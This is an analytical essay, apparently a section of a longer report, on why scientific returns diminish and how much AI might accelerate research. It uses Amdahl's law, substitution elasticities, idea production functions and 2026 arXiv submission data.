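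The historical evidence roughly fits the logarithmic law. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), Wagner-Döbler compared the number of people working in nineteenth-century physics and mathematics with the number of first-rate contributors. Both fields followed the law except in their early years, when returns were better, though the ratio fluctuated a lot. Mathematicians had no expensive instruments to buy, so the cost of equipment can't be the only reason for diminishing returns. However, returns in mathematics diminished only for the best work, since the number of new theorems and formulas grew at least as fast as the effort.

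Discovery might also slow because scientists have become worse at it. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (Works in Progress, 2022) raises this objection to the low-hanging fruit argument and compares ideas to oil, which people have repeatedly expected to run short, but better technology has made more of it accessible. New fields also bring new easy discoveries. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in the forum post *To what extent have ideas and scientific discoveries gotten harder to find?*, points out that Newton and Einstein could not have made the discoveries of machine learning because they didn't have the chips. The low-hanging fruit argument is therefore much stronger for a single field than for science as a whole.

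AI can supply more labour for the hard discoveries that remain, but it cannot bring back the easy ones. In *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, Holden Karnofsky argues that ideas naturally get harder to find, and names population growth as one of the likeliest ways to avoid stagnation. AI workers could have a similar effect. If Rescher's law holds, each doubling of the workforce would still add only *k* discoveries, but would cost less money. AI may also solve easy problems that people never got round to, though each field would get that benefit only once.

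### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), Benjamin Jones argues that because nobody is born knowing what earlier researchers discovered, each generation has to study for longer or specialise more narrowly as knowledge accumulates. Longer study leaves fewer years for research, and specialists depend on collaborators. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin's expertise to turn their design into a working chip.

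Jones tested the theory on American patents from 1975 to 1999, using a public website to find the birth dates of about 56,000 inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at first invention rose by about eight months per decade, and people who invented alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents.

In fields where patents built on a greater number of earlier patents, teams were larger and inventors more specialised. But the average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every field. Jones suggests that people would avoid a field that required years of extra study for the same reward, so inventors in demanding fields specialise more instead of studying longer.

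The burden can also shrink, as it did in physics when quantum mechanics made some of the older knowledge less necessary. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, found that the average age at which physicists did their Nobel-winning work rose from 37 before 1905 to 50 after 1985, but fell in between. By their estimate, people under about 40 did 78% of the prizewinning work in physics around 1934, compared with 60% before 1905 and 19% by 2000. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, but two years later, at 23, he developed one of the first versions of quantum mechanics.

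The essay *Against the burden of knowledge* generalises from such cases. Copernicus made centuries of work on Earth-centred astronomy unnecessary, and modern scientists use computers and electron microscopes without knowing how to build them. The essay also argues that decaying academic institutions could explain why researchers are older and teams are larger. But Jones found the same trends among inventors at companies, so universities can't be the whole explanation. A reader of the essay replied that students still learn Newton's mechanics, and that anyone who wants to replace a theory has to understand it first.

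AI should help most with the time it takes to learn a field. Every human expert has to start from the beginning, whereas developers can train a model once and copy it as often as they like. The best agents hardly needed the web to solve TheoPhysEval's problems, which span more fields than any one physicist knows. GPT-6 Astra also let Nathaniel Craig work on grid methods he had apparently never used.

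Scientists seem to be moving between fields more. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, studied 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing already explored more than others before ChatGPT, and the gap widened afterward. The study can't show that AI caused this. If it did, it seems to have helped experts move into other fields more than it helped beginners catch up, because established scientists moved further from their usual literature while junior ones hardly changed.

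*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) found that researchers specialised more in particular tasks after ChatGPT appeared. The data were statements of who did what in 117,211 papers from the journal *PLOS ONE*. Fewer people shared each task, and each person did a narrower range of tasks. This is compatible with researchers working on more subjects, since a programmer can work on many subjects while only programming. The changes were mostly in newly formed teams, so established groups may be slow to benefit from AI.

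AI does not remove the need for expertise altogether. The survey *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) concludes that language models reduce the work of gathering literature but leave researchers with more to verify. A physicist who uses an AI system to move into an unfamiliar field may not notice when the system is wrong. It is also unclear how much faster science would progress without the burden of knowledge, because in Jones's model this burden slows growth in much the same way as the loss of easy discoveries.

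### The cost of evidence

In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher (1996) compares science to exploring a territory made up of physical conditions such as temperature, pressure and particle energy. People began with the conditions around them, and each generation of instruments opens up a new region. Once scientists have made the main discoveries there, they need better instruments to go further. Rescher doesn't think science will run out of things to discover, and in *Priceless Knowledge?* he argues that the limit on science is what people can afford.

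The rising price of colliders is the clearest example of evidence becoming more expensive, although the same instrument usually gets cheaper with time. Rescher mentions a device for measuring how quickly a gas loses its radioactivity, which began in research laboratories around 1900 and reached high schools about half a century later. By then it was useless for research because physicists had already made the discoveries it allowed. DESI is a better counterexample because it may have led to a fundamental discovery for a small fraction of a collider's price. The cost of evidence rises steeply when physicists keep going in one direction, such as higher energy, but they can sometimes find a cheaper direction.

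Calculation can replace measurement only when scientists know the relevant laws and can solve the equations accurately enough. Physicists know the laws that govern electrons in ordinary materials, so AI could rule out many candidate materials before anyone makes a sample. In fundamental physics, scientists are still looking for the laws, and a simulation of collisions based on the Standard Model can't produce a particle that the model lacks.

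Returns may fall because some systems are hard to predict even when their laws are known. Gros argues in *Pushing the Complexity Barrier* that established sciences are approaching limits set by the complexity of what they study, and uses weather forecasting as an example. Small errors in today's measurements grow rapidly over the forecast period, so each extra day of useful forecast requires much more accurate observations. AI can reduce the computing a forecast needs, but it can't supply missing measurements.

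AI can still reduce the cost of evidence by designing more sensitive instruments or extracting more from existing data, but the savings don't cover the cost of building a collider tunnel.

### Crowded fields

More researchers publish more papers, and beyond some point this may make it harder for any new idea to catch on. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to consider judge each one by how it relates to famous work, so they overlook ideas that don't fit. New ideas also compete with each other, which Chu and Evans compare to grains falling on a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, a single one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other.

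They tested this on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. When it published 100,000, the top 1% received 16.7%. The table shows estimates for small and large fields in general.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
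| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | Less than a year |
| Papers with a positive disruption index | 49% | 13% |

Very few papers in large fields ever reach the top, so the middle row is less encouraging than it may look. The few that succeed rise almost at once, which suggests that a good idea can no longer win support gradually as readers discover it.

The disruption figures are the weakest part of this evidence, because missing records and longer reference lists distort the index. The citation findings are more secure, but they don't show that crowding slows progress. In a supplement, Chu and Evans consider whether fields develop a settled core of important papers as they mature, and whether they grow because that core is fruitful. They find that size still matters after allowing for time, but they can't rule this explanation out.

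A field can also advance while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has held that position since 1982, and the field has obviously advanced since then. That paper describes a way to measure protein, and people will keep citing a useful method whatever else they discover. Day (2021), in *It's all too much*, an editorial in Physics Today, argued that methods papers don't explain the whole pattern in physics, because the most-cited papers in a leading applied physics journal are not about methods. But applied physics is the only branch of physics among the ten largest fields in the study, so the results may not apply to a small field like quantum gravity.

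AI could easily make crowding worse. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* describes a study in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, though productive scientists may simply be more likely to adopt AI. The study also links AI to a narrower range of topics.

*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to predict how scientists would respond to AI. If AI mainly makes it easier to publish results they already have, they will publish weaker ones. If it mainly helps them find promising projects, they will become more selective, because they could spend the time it takes to write up a mediocre result on a better project. In both cases their time becomes more valuable, so they have a reason to move on sooner and refine each paper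 less.

AI could also reduce crowding by helping people check papers. According to a blog post on Chu and Evans's study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), the gene-editing tool CRISPR and deep learning spread quickly through large fields because individual researchers could easily confirm that they worked. If AI can test an unknown physicist's calculation in an hour, readers need to rely less on famous names. AI would help less with a new theory whose predictions nobody can yet measure.

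### Institutions and fashion

Scientists may also be less productive because of how universities and funders treat them. Works in Progress argues that citations were once a fair guide to good work but became less reliable when careers began to depend on them. It also cites studies in which scientists spend nearly half their time on grant applications.

The best evidence that established scientists can hold a field back comes from biomedicine. According to Works in Progress, when an eminent researcher dies unexpectedly, former collaborators publish less, while newcomers enter the field and do unusually influential work. Because the deaths are unexpected, the change is hard to attribute to anything else. This shows that eminent scientists can keep others out, but it would help explain falling returns only if they do so more than they used to.

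Returns may be falling partly because the scientific workforce is ageing. In May 2026 *Science* published a study of 12.5 million scientists' careers. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports that older scientists' papers made more new connections between existing ideas but were less disruptive. With each year a scientist aged, the papers they cited became about a month older. James Evans, who also co-wrote the crowding study, blames career pressure as well as age, saying in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that well-known scholars are pushed to return to the work that made them famous.

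This study also relies on the disruption index. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, calculated from the study's data that the countries with the largest share of disruptive papers are Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%). China's share is 26.9%, although its scientists are at a similar career stage on average. This ranking suggests that the index mostly measures citation habits rather than breakthroughs.

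Critics of physics institutions mainly blame fashion, such as theorists' long attachment to naturalness. Different fashions might have led to better theories or different experiments, but they would not have changed what the Large Hadron Collider found. Research productivity also fell in the chip industry, where companies have strong reasons to drop fashionable ideas that don't work. Bad institutions probably waste a lot of effort, but nobody has shown that they account for most of the decline.

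AI might make fashion in research worse, because language models learn from published work and could repeat its consensus. The machine learning tests give this some support, because models mostly reused existing ideas, but so did the human experts in TasteVal.

Language models can also find connections that people have missed. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Berkeley Lab trained a much simpler model on about 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. They then trained versions of it on only older abstracts and used them to suggest materials that might turn heat into electricity. The models' top fifty suggestions were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen materials to become the subject of such research within five years, so the literature already contained clues that researchers had not yet acted on. But the test measured how well the models predicted what scientists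 would study next, which depends partly on fashion.

GPT-6 Astra made progress on an approach to the weak force that specialists had largely abandoned, but Craig chose the approach. Models can evidently work on unfashionable ideas when asked, but there is little evidence that they look for such ideas themselves.

AI also makes it easier to work on unfashionable problems. A theorist who can do a major calculation for $1,000 doesn't need a grant committee's approval, although an experimenter usually still does. AI won't necessarily save much time on grant applications. Works in Progress compares them to an auction in which every bidder pays, so applicants keep adding effort until they gain almost nothing. If AI makes each application easier to write, scientists may just write more of them for the same pool of money.

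The table rates the evidence that each cause lowers returns, along with the likely effect of AI.

| Cause | Strength of evidence | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy discoveries come first | Strong within a field, weaker for science as a whole | Cheaper labour for problems that stay hard |
| Burden of knowledge | Good on training and teams, but the effect on progress is uncertain | Large reduction, if someone can check the work |
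| Cost of evidence | Strong for colliders, mixed elsewhere in physics | Small where the laws are unknown, larger where calculation can replace measurement |
| Crowding | Good on citations, weak on progress | Worse if AI mainly writes papers, better if it mainly checks them |
| Institutions and fashion | Suggestive, with no good estimate of the size | Cheaper to pursue unfashionable theories, but the same career incentives |

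## How much faster could science go if AI did part of the work?

Science as a whole could speed up far less than the tasks that AI takes over. If AI makes half of a project a hundred times as fast, the project still takes about half as long as before. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work. New discoveries also get harder as technology advances, so a one-off jump in research effort raises growth only temporarily. The best-known forecasts of a century's progress in a decade depend on ways around these limits, and even the forecasters expect less from AI in particle physics than in most other fields.

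### Speeding up part of a project

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to research. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on tasks AI can speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes them. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *p* for the other tasks and *p*/*s* for these, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

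1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Tasks 10 times faster | Tasks 100 times faster | Tasks instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

Once AI is a hundred times faster at 80% of the work, making it even faster hardly matters, but extending that speedup to 95% of the work more than triples the overall speedup. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the law to AI research, where speeding up some tasks a hundredfold would achieve little if many bottlenecks remained.

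The law also lets us check reports of large speedups. Matthew Schwartz estimated that Claude made him six to eleven times as fast at a long calculation in particle theory. For that to be possible, Claude must have sped up at least 83% of the work he would have done alone for a sixfold gain, or 91% for an elevenfold gain. Shares that large are plausible for a calculation with a fixed question, but not for a project that includes a year of building apparatus.

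Amdahl's law holds if people do the tasks one after another, every task remains necessary, and the tasks that AI doesn't do take as long as before. In practice those tasks may take longer, because someone has to check the AI's work. If AI makes 80% of a project a hundred times faster, but checking takes a tenth of the project's original length, the overall speedup falls from 4.8 times to 3.2 times.

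People can also get around this limit by rearranging the work. Suppose a ten-month project consists of five months of calculation and fifty measurements that take three days each. Making the calculation a hundred times faster only halves the total time. But if the team also uses the faster calculation to predict forty of the measurements instead of making them, the project takes just over one month. A second set of apparatus would save more time, unless each measurement depends on the result of the last.

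The law also describes how long one particular project takes, but researchers may choose a bigger project instead, as Schwartz did when AI made his calculations faster. A field can run more projects at once too, if it has enough of the resources AI does not supply.

### Unlimited thinking and a fixed number of experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. If σ is one or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. If σ is between zero and one, more of the plentiful input helps, but only up to a limit.

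Let *L* be the amount of thinking that goes into a field and *E* the number of experiments, both equal to 1 today. If they have equal weight and σ is one half, output is

*Y* = 1 / (½/*L* + ½/*E*).

Today *Y* is 1. With ten times as much thinking it rises to 1.8, with a hundred times to 1.98, and with an unlimited amount to 2. The field can get beyond 2 only by doing more experiments. The same limit applies if the scarce input is human judgment instead. With *E* fixed, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for *p* = ½, except that AI adds labour instead of speeding up existing labour.

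Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the limit at other values of σ. If a share *c* of current costs goes on tasks that AI will do without limit, output can rise by at most a factor of

(1/(1 − *c*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Share of costs that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
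| 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited AI labour could therefore multiply output by less than four or by thousands, depending on a number that nobody has established for physics. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the American economy, but that value may not apply to research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same kind of formula to study AI research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments.

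### Weak links

Charles Jones, the Jones of that pair, also worked on the study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. (Benjamin Jones, who studied the burden of knowledge, is a different economist.) In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. He thinks AI may well make economies grow faster, but that the large gains will come only after it has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's summary of his argument is titled *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

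In an earlier paper with Philippe Aghion, published in 2019, both economists named Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation and argued that hard-to-improve tasks could limit growth. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the others, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the paper's model, growth could still become explosive if AI automated everything, including the production of ideas.

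Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This is Amdahl's law on the scale of an economy, since most of the gain came from automating more tasks.

They then simulate the future. Automation produces more ideas, which make further automation possible, so growth accelerates. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite shortly before 2060, which means the model no longer applies. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to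 the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its history of automation is based on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines were doing in which year. Halving those automation rates changes several results a lot. The large difference between the two simulations is probably more informative than either simulation alone.

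Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, the bottleneck tasks that limit overall output. But weak links can be strengthened. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

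In physics, AI can also strengthen a weak link without taking over the task. The formula above holds the number of experiments, *E*, fixed, but a better instrument is equivalent to more experiments. If someone builds one of the gravitational-wave detectors that Mario Krenn's group designed with AI, *E* will in effect rise for the signals that detector picks up.

### A tenfold rise in research effort

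Making discoveries faster also uses up the easier ones sooner. Economists model this with an idea production function, which gives the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses a standard version:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β).

- *A* is the level of technology, and its growth rate is its percentage improvement per year.
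- *S* is research effort, the effective number of researchers.
- λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is 0.75, they produce only 1.7 times as much, because some of them do the same work at the same time.
- β is, as before, the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology improves by 1%.
- α is a constant that depends on the units.

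Forethought uses a β of 3.1 for the American economy, based on figures from Bloom and colleagues for 1930 to 2015. That value applies when λ is 1. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its historical rate, technology eventually grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3%, a year.

Now suppose AI makes research effort ten times as large and keeps it ten times as large as it would have been. Growth jumps to 13% a year. But better technology makes further ideas harder to find, so growth starts falling at once. It is back to 1.3% when *A*^β is ten times as high as it would have been without AI. Technology itself is then higher by a factor of

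10^(1/3.1) ≈ 2.1.

| Years after the jump in effort | Growth compared with no AI | Level of technology compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 7.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 3.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 30 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Long run | The same | 2.1 times |

In the first decade, science would still make about 44 years' worth of normal progress. In the long run, technology would be about 58 years ahead of where it would have been without AI. Research effort growing at 4% a year also takes about 58 years to increase tenfold, so AI would have brought forward an increase that was coming anyway.

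With a λ of 0.75, Forethought uses a β of 2.4. Growth then rises only 5.6-fold at first, but the long-run gain in technology is still about 2.1 times. The two long-run results are close because past growth shows the ratio of λ to β much more clearly than either number alone.

This example also assumes that AI labour can substitute for every part of research effort, including experiments. If experiments stay fixed, σ is one half, and labour and experiments have equal weights, unlimited AI labour only doubles *S*. Growth then doubles at first, and the long-run level of technology is about 25% higher (2^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.25).

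These percentages don't apply directly to physics, because β comes from economic growth and physics has no agreed measure of *A*. Nicholas Rescher's logarithmic law also implies that a tenfold rise in resources brings only a one-off gain.

### When AI also improves AI

A single jump in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily, but effort that keeps growing at a higher rate can sustain the faster progress. In the idea production function, the growth rate of technology eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If effort grew by 40% a year instead of 4%, technology would eventually grow ten times as fast, for as long as effort kept growing at that rate.

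Human research effort can't grow that fast, but AI labour might. In early 2025 Forethought estimated that AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year if trends continued, with more efficient models contributing a factor of ten and more chips a factor of 2.5. The estimate rests partly on a 500-fold fall, in under three years, in the price of reaching a given score on a general knowledge test. A lower price for the same score doesn't show that models can do a physicist's work, though, and these growth rates matter for physics only once they can.

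AI research could go on accelerating if AI systems improve their own software fast enough, because more efficient AI lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times AI efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that all AI research is automated, the number of chips stays fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If *r* is 2, the second doubling takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. If *r* is ½, they take two years and four years. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year, so doublings get faster only if *r* is above 1.

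Most inventions are far below that line. Forethought gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers develop the next photocopier slightly faster, but nobody expected photocopiers to improve explosively. For AI software, Forethought cites evidence that doubling research effort has usually more than doubled efficiency, and estimates about a 50% chance that progress will accelerate.

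More efficient AI software may not be enough to sustain accelerating growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the number of AI researchers that a given set of computers can run from the range of tasks those researchers can do. Greater efficiency increases their number, but if their abilities don't also improve fast enough, humans become the limiting factor and growth slows. If abilities improve without efficiency, there are too few AI researchers to sustain the acceleration. The closer σ is to one, the more slowly abilities can improve without limiting growth.

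### Decades of biology in a few years

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI systems, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for weeks and thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The 5 to 10 years start only when such AI exists. Agents that could not do ordinary research jobs to an employer's standard in November 2026 do not yet meet that description.

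Amodei proposes considering the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a project would achieve if the people or machines working on it were smarter. He does not expect intelligence to solve everything at once, because these returns are limited by the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, rules and habits in society, and the laws of physics. Benjamin Jones has since tried to quantify the idea. In his model, the gain in any field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks, which correspond roughly to *p*, *s* and σ.

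The case for a tenfold speedup in biology rests on a small number of discoveries. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He gives three reasons to believe that smarter researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often:

- The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend on skill more than on luck or long experiments.
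- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- They often come from small projects that few people thought promising, so money was not the main constraint.

Amodei gives good reasons to think that intelligence matters in biology, but his figures produce a tenfold speedup only if the rest of biology speeds up along with the major discoveries. If major discoveries contribute half of all progress independently of everything else, making them ten times as often raises the total rate of progress 5.5-fold. If they instead take up half the time in a sequence of steps, and the other steps take as long as before, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8. Amodei expects the rest of biology to speed up too, because he believes most other progress follows from the major discoveries.

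Clinical trials are the hardest part of that sequence to speed up. Designing the AI-designed drug rentosertib instantly would have cut the time to the first results on its benefits by less than a third. Amodei argues that trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. He thinks better drugs could take about a year from start to finish, with many trials running in parallel.

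This is plausible for treatments with large, rapid effects. It is less convincing for anti-ageing drugs, which Amodei also hopes for, because researchers would have to follow patients for decades unless they found an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. He recognises this problem and suggests looking for such signs.

He is very sceptical that AI could fit a hundred years of progress in biology into one, because researchers need to learn from one experiment before they design the next. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, but that would also be at least a hundredfold speedup, so the upper end of his forecast is unclear.

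### A century in a decade

In Forethought's forecast, which covers technology as a whole, fitting a century of progress into ten years requires research effort to increase about 600-fold over the decade. If the rate of progress scales with effort to the power of 0.75 (the parameter λ), an immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort makes progress ten times as fast. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find, a further 29-fold increase over the decade. Multiplying the two increases gives about 620.

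In Forethought's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year once AI matches human researchers, a factor of about ten million over the decade. In the simple model, that would produce roughly 300 years' worth of progress.

The gap between 600 and ten million is a comfortable margin against the diminishing returns in the idea production function, but no amount of AI labour can overcome the limit from imperfect substitution. If AI could take over half of research and σ were one half, experiments and other human work would have to expand 300-fold to raise total research effort 600-fold. If AI could take over 95%, they would still have to expand 30-fold.

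*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that the need for experiments and equipment would make progress slower than in the simple model, but argues that a century of progress in a decade would still be likely. With almost free labour, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the data. High returns would also attract investment in laboratories, where AI systems would at first direct human workers and later use robots. In effect, the paper argues that *E* would grow too. Some of it could grow quickly, but expanding laboratories 30-fold within a decade would require an unprecedented industrial boom.

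Forethought also argues that overall progress is an average, so it is not limited by the slowest field. A century of progress in a decade would be possible even with none in medicine or high-energy particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced enough. This makes the forecast easier to meet but less relevant to anyone waiting for a new theory of matter. It also conflicts with the weak-links argument, which holds that people need progress in many areas together and that better algorithms cannot substitute for a cure.

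A different formula weakens the forecast further. The economist Phil Trammell suggested to Forethought that AI workers would first do the tasks that can be done in parallel, after which additional workers would mostly wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Growth then depends on the logarithm of research effort instead of a power of it. With ten million times the effort, growth rises from 1.5% to about 20% a year, or 13-fold, even if ideas do not get harder to find. Growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade, so if effort grows at a steady rate, the decade produces about 70 years of normal progress. Forethought concedes that its case is no longer clear under this formula.

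### What the forecasters disagree about

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan criticised the idea that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), and linked to Amodei's essay as an example. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. Two of them earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet.

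The criticism is partly unfair to Amodei, who lists human institutions among his limits and expects intelligence to be heavily bottlenecked at first. Both sides want to reform clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues object to treating trials as a fixed obstacle and ask what prevents drugs from being tested in computer simulations. The two sides mainly disagree about how fast 1 − *p*, the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up, can shrink. Amodei expects AI to find ways around most obstacles within a few years, while Kapoor and colleagues expect reform to go only as fast as institutions change.

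The Economic Innovation Group objects to Amodei's "country of geniuses" on different grounds, arguing that countries have already added a great many researchers and that ideas still face barriers to implementation. The idea production function would predict the first point, since a high β cancels out the extra effort. None of these models covers the second, because they treat an idea as progress as soon as someone has it.

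| Who disagrees | What they disagree about | View that implies faster progress | View that implies slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei; Kapoor and colleagues | How fast 1 − *p* shrinks | AI gets around most obstacles within a decade | Institutions change at their own speed |
| Forethought; Jones and Tonetti | σ, both between tasks and between fields | Fast fields and better experiments make up for slow ones | The slowest essential tasks hold back the rest |
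| Forethought; Trammell's variant | Returns to more researchers at once | A power of effort, with λ about 0.75 | The logarithm of effort |
| Amodei; Economic Innovation Group | The step from ideas to growth | Large discoveries spread once they exist | Ideas face barriers to implementation |

Faster AI alone would not settle any of these disagreements. Someone who expects σ to be low can accept every forecast of the number of AI workers and still predict modest growth.

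There is much less disagreement about particle physics. Amodei writes that today's particle physicists are ingenious and have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them. He adds that it is not clear superintelligence would help them drastically. Forethought groups the field with drug development, where slow or expensive experiments hold back progress. Agrawal and colleagues contrast biology, which has abundant data, with physics, which has few anomalies for AI to work on.

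Amodei makes an exception for the construction of a bigger accelerator, which AI might speed up. By Amdahl's law, even this would shorten only the engineering part of the wait, not the years governments spend deciding whether to pay for it.

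## Is AI speeding science up already, and how can one tell?

AI has sped up many physicists' calculations, and physicists are now posting far more papers, but there is still no good evidence that any field of physics is settling its questions faster. Most figures count papers, which AI makes easier to write whether or not they contain anything new. One study that seemed to measure AI's effect on a laboratory directly turned out to be unreliable.

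### The jump in high-energy theory papers

Physicists usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online server, before a journal reviews them. From January to October 2026, they posted about 30% more papers in high-energy theory, the category that includes string theory and quantum field theory, than in the same months of 2025. Annual growth had not exceeded 8% in any of the previous twenty years, according to Huxiu. The increase sped up during the year. Woit's *HEP-TH and AI* (2026) puts it at about a third by the summer and 49% in August. In the comments on that post, Matt von Hippel mentions an analysis that found the sharp rise began in April and May. AI is the most likely cause, since nothing else in the field changed so abruptly.

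Woit had raised an earlier, false alarm in February, when he found 1,192 papers for December 2025, compared with 780 for December 2024. The search he used filed each paper under the date of its latest revision. A paper posted in December 2024 and revised in March therefore dropped out of the December count, while few papers from December 2025 had been revised yet. This way of counting always makes recent months look busier than they were. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, describes asking Claude Code to check Woit's numbers. It confirmed them within minutes, but Chang was the one who noticed that the search also offered original submission dates. Woit has since corrected the mistake, and his later figures use the original dates. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham warns of the same error in economics, where growth has risen only from 14% to 19% a year on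 the correct dates.

Other fields have grown quickly too. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Journals that use ScholarOne, a system for handling manuscripts, received 33% more submissions in early 2026 than a year before, after growth of 17% the previous year, according to Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*

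It is hard to tell how many of these papers AI helped to write. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) discusses an estimate that more than half of recent astronomy papers had help from a language model, though very few declared it. The estimate relies on words that have become suspiciously common. To convert that excess into a share of papers, researchers need to know how often astronomers would use those words today if language models didn't exist, which nobody can observe. The models may also have helped only with the wording and not with the science. In mathematics, 25% of preprints from August 2026 acknowledged AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

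### Why more papers need not mean more progress

The number of papers goes up both when AI helps a physicist solve a harder problem and when it helps someone write up a result that was not worth publishing.

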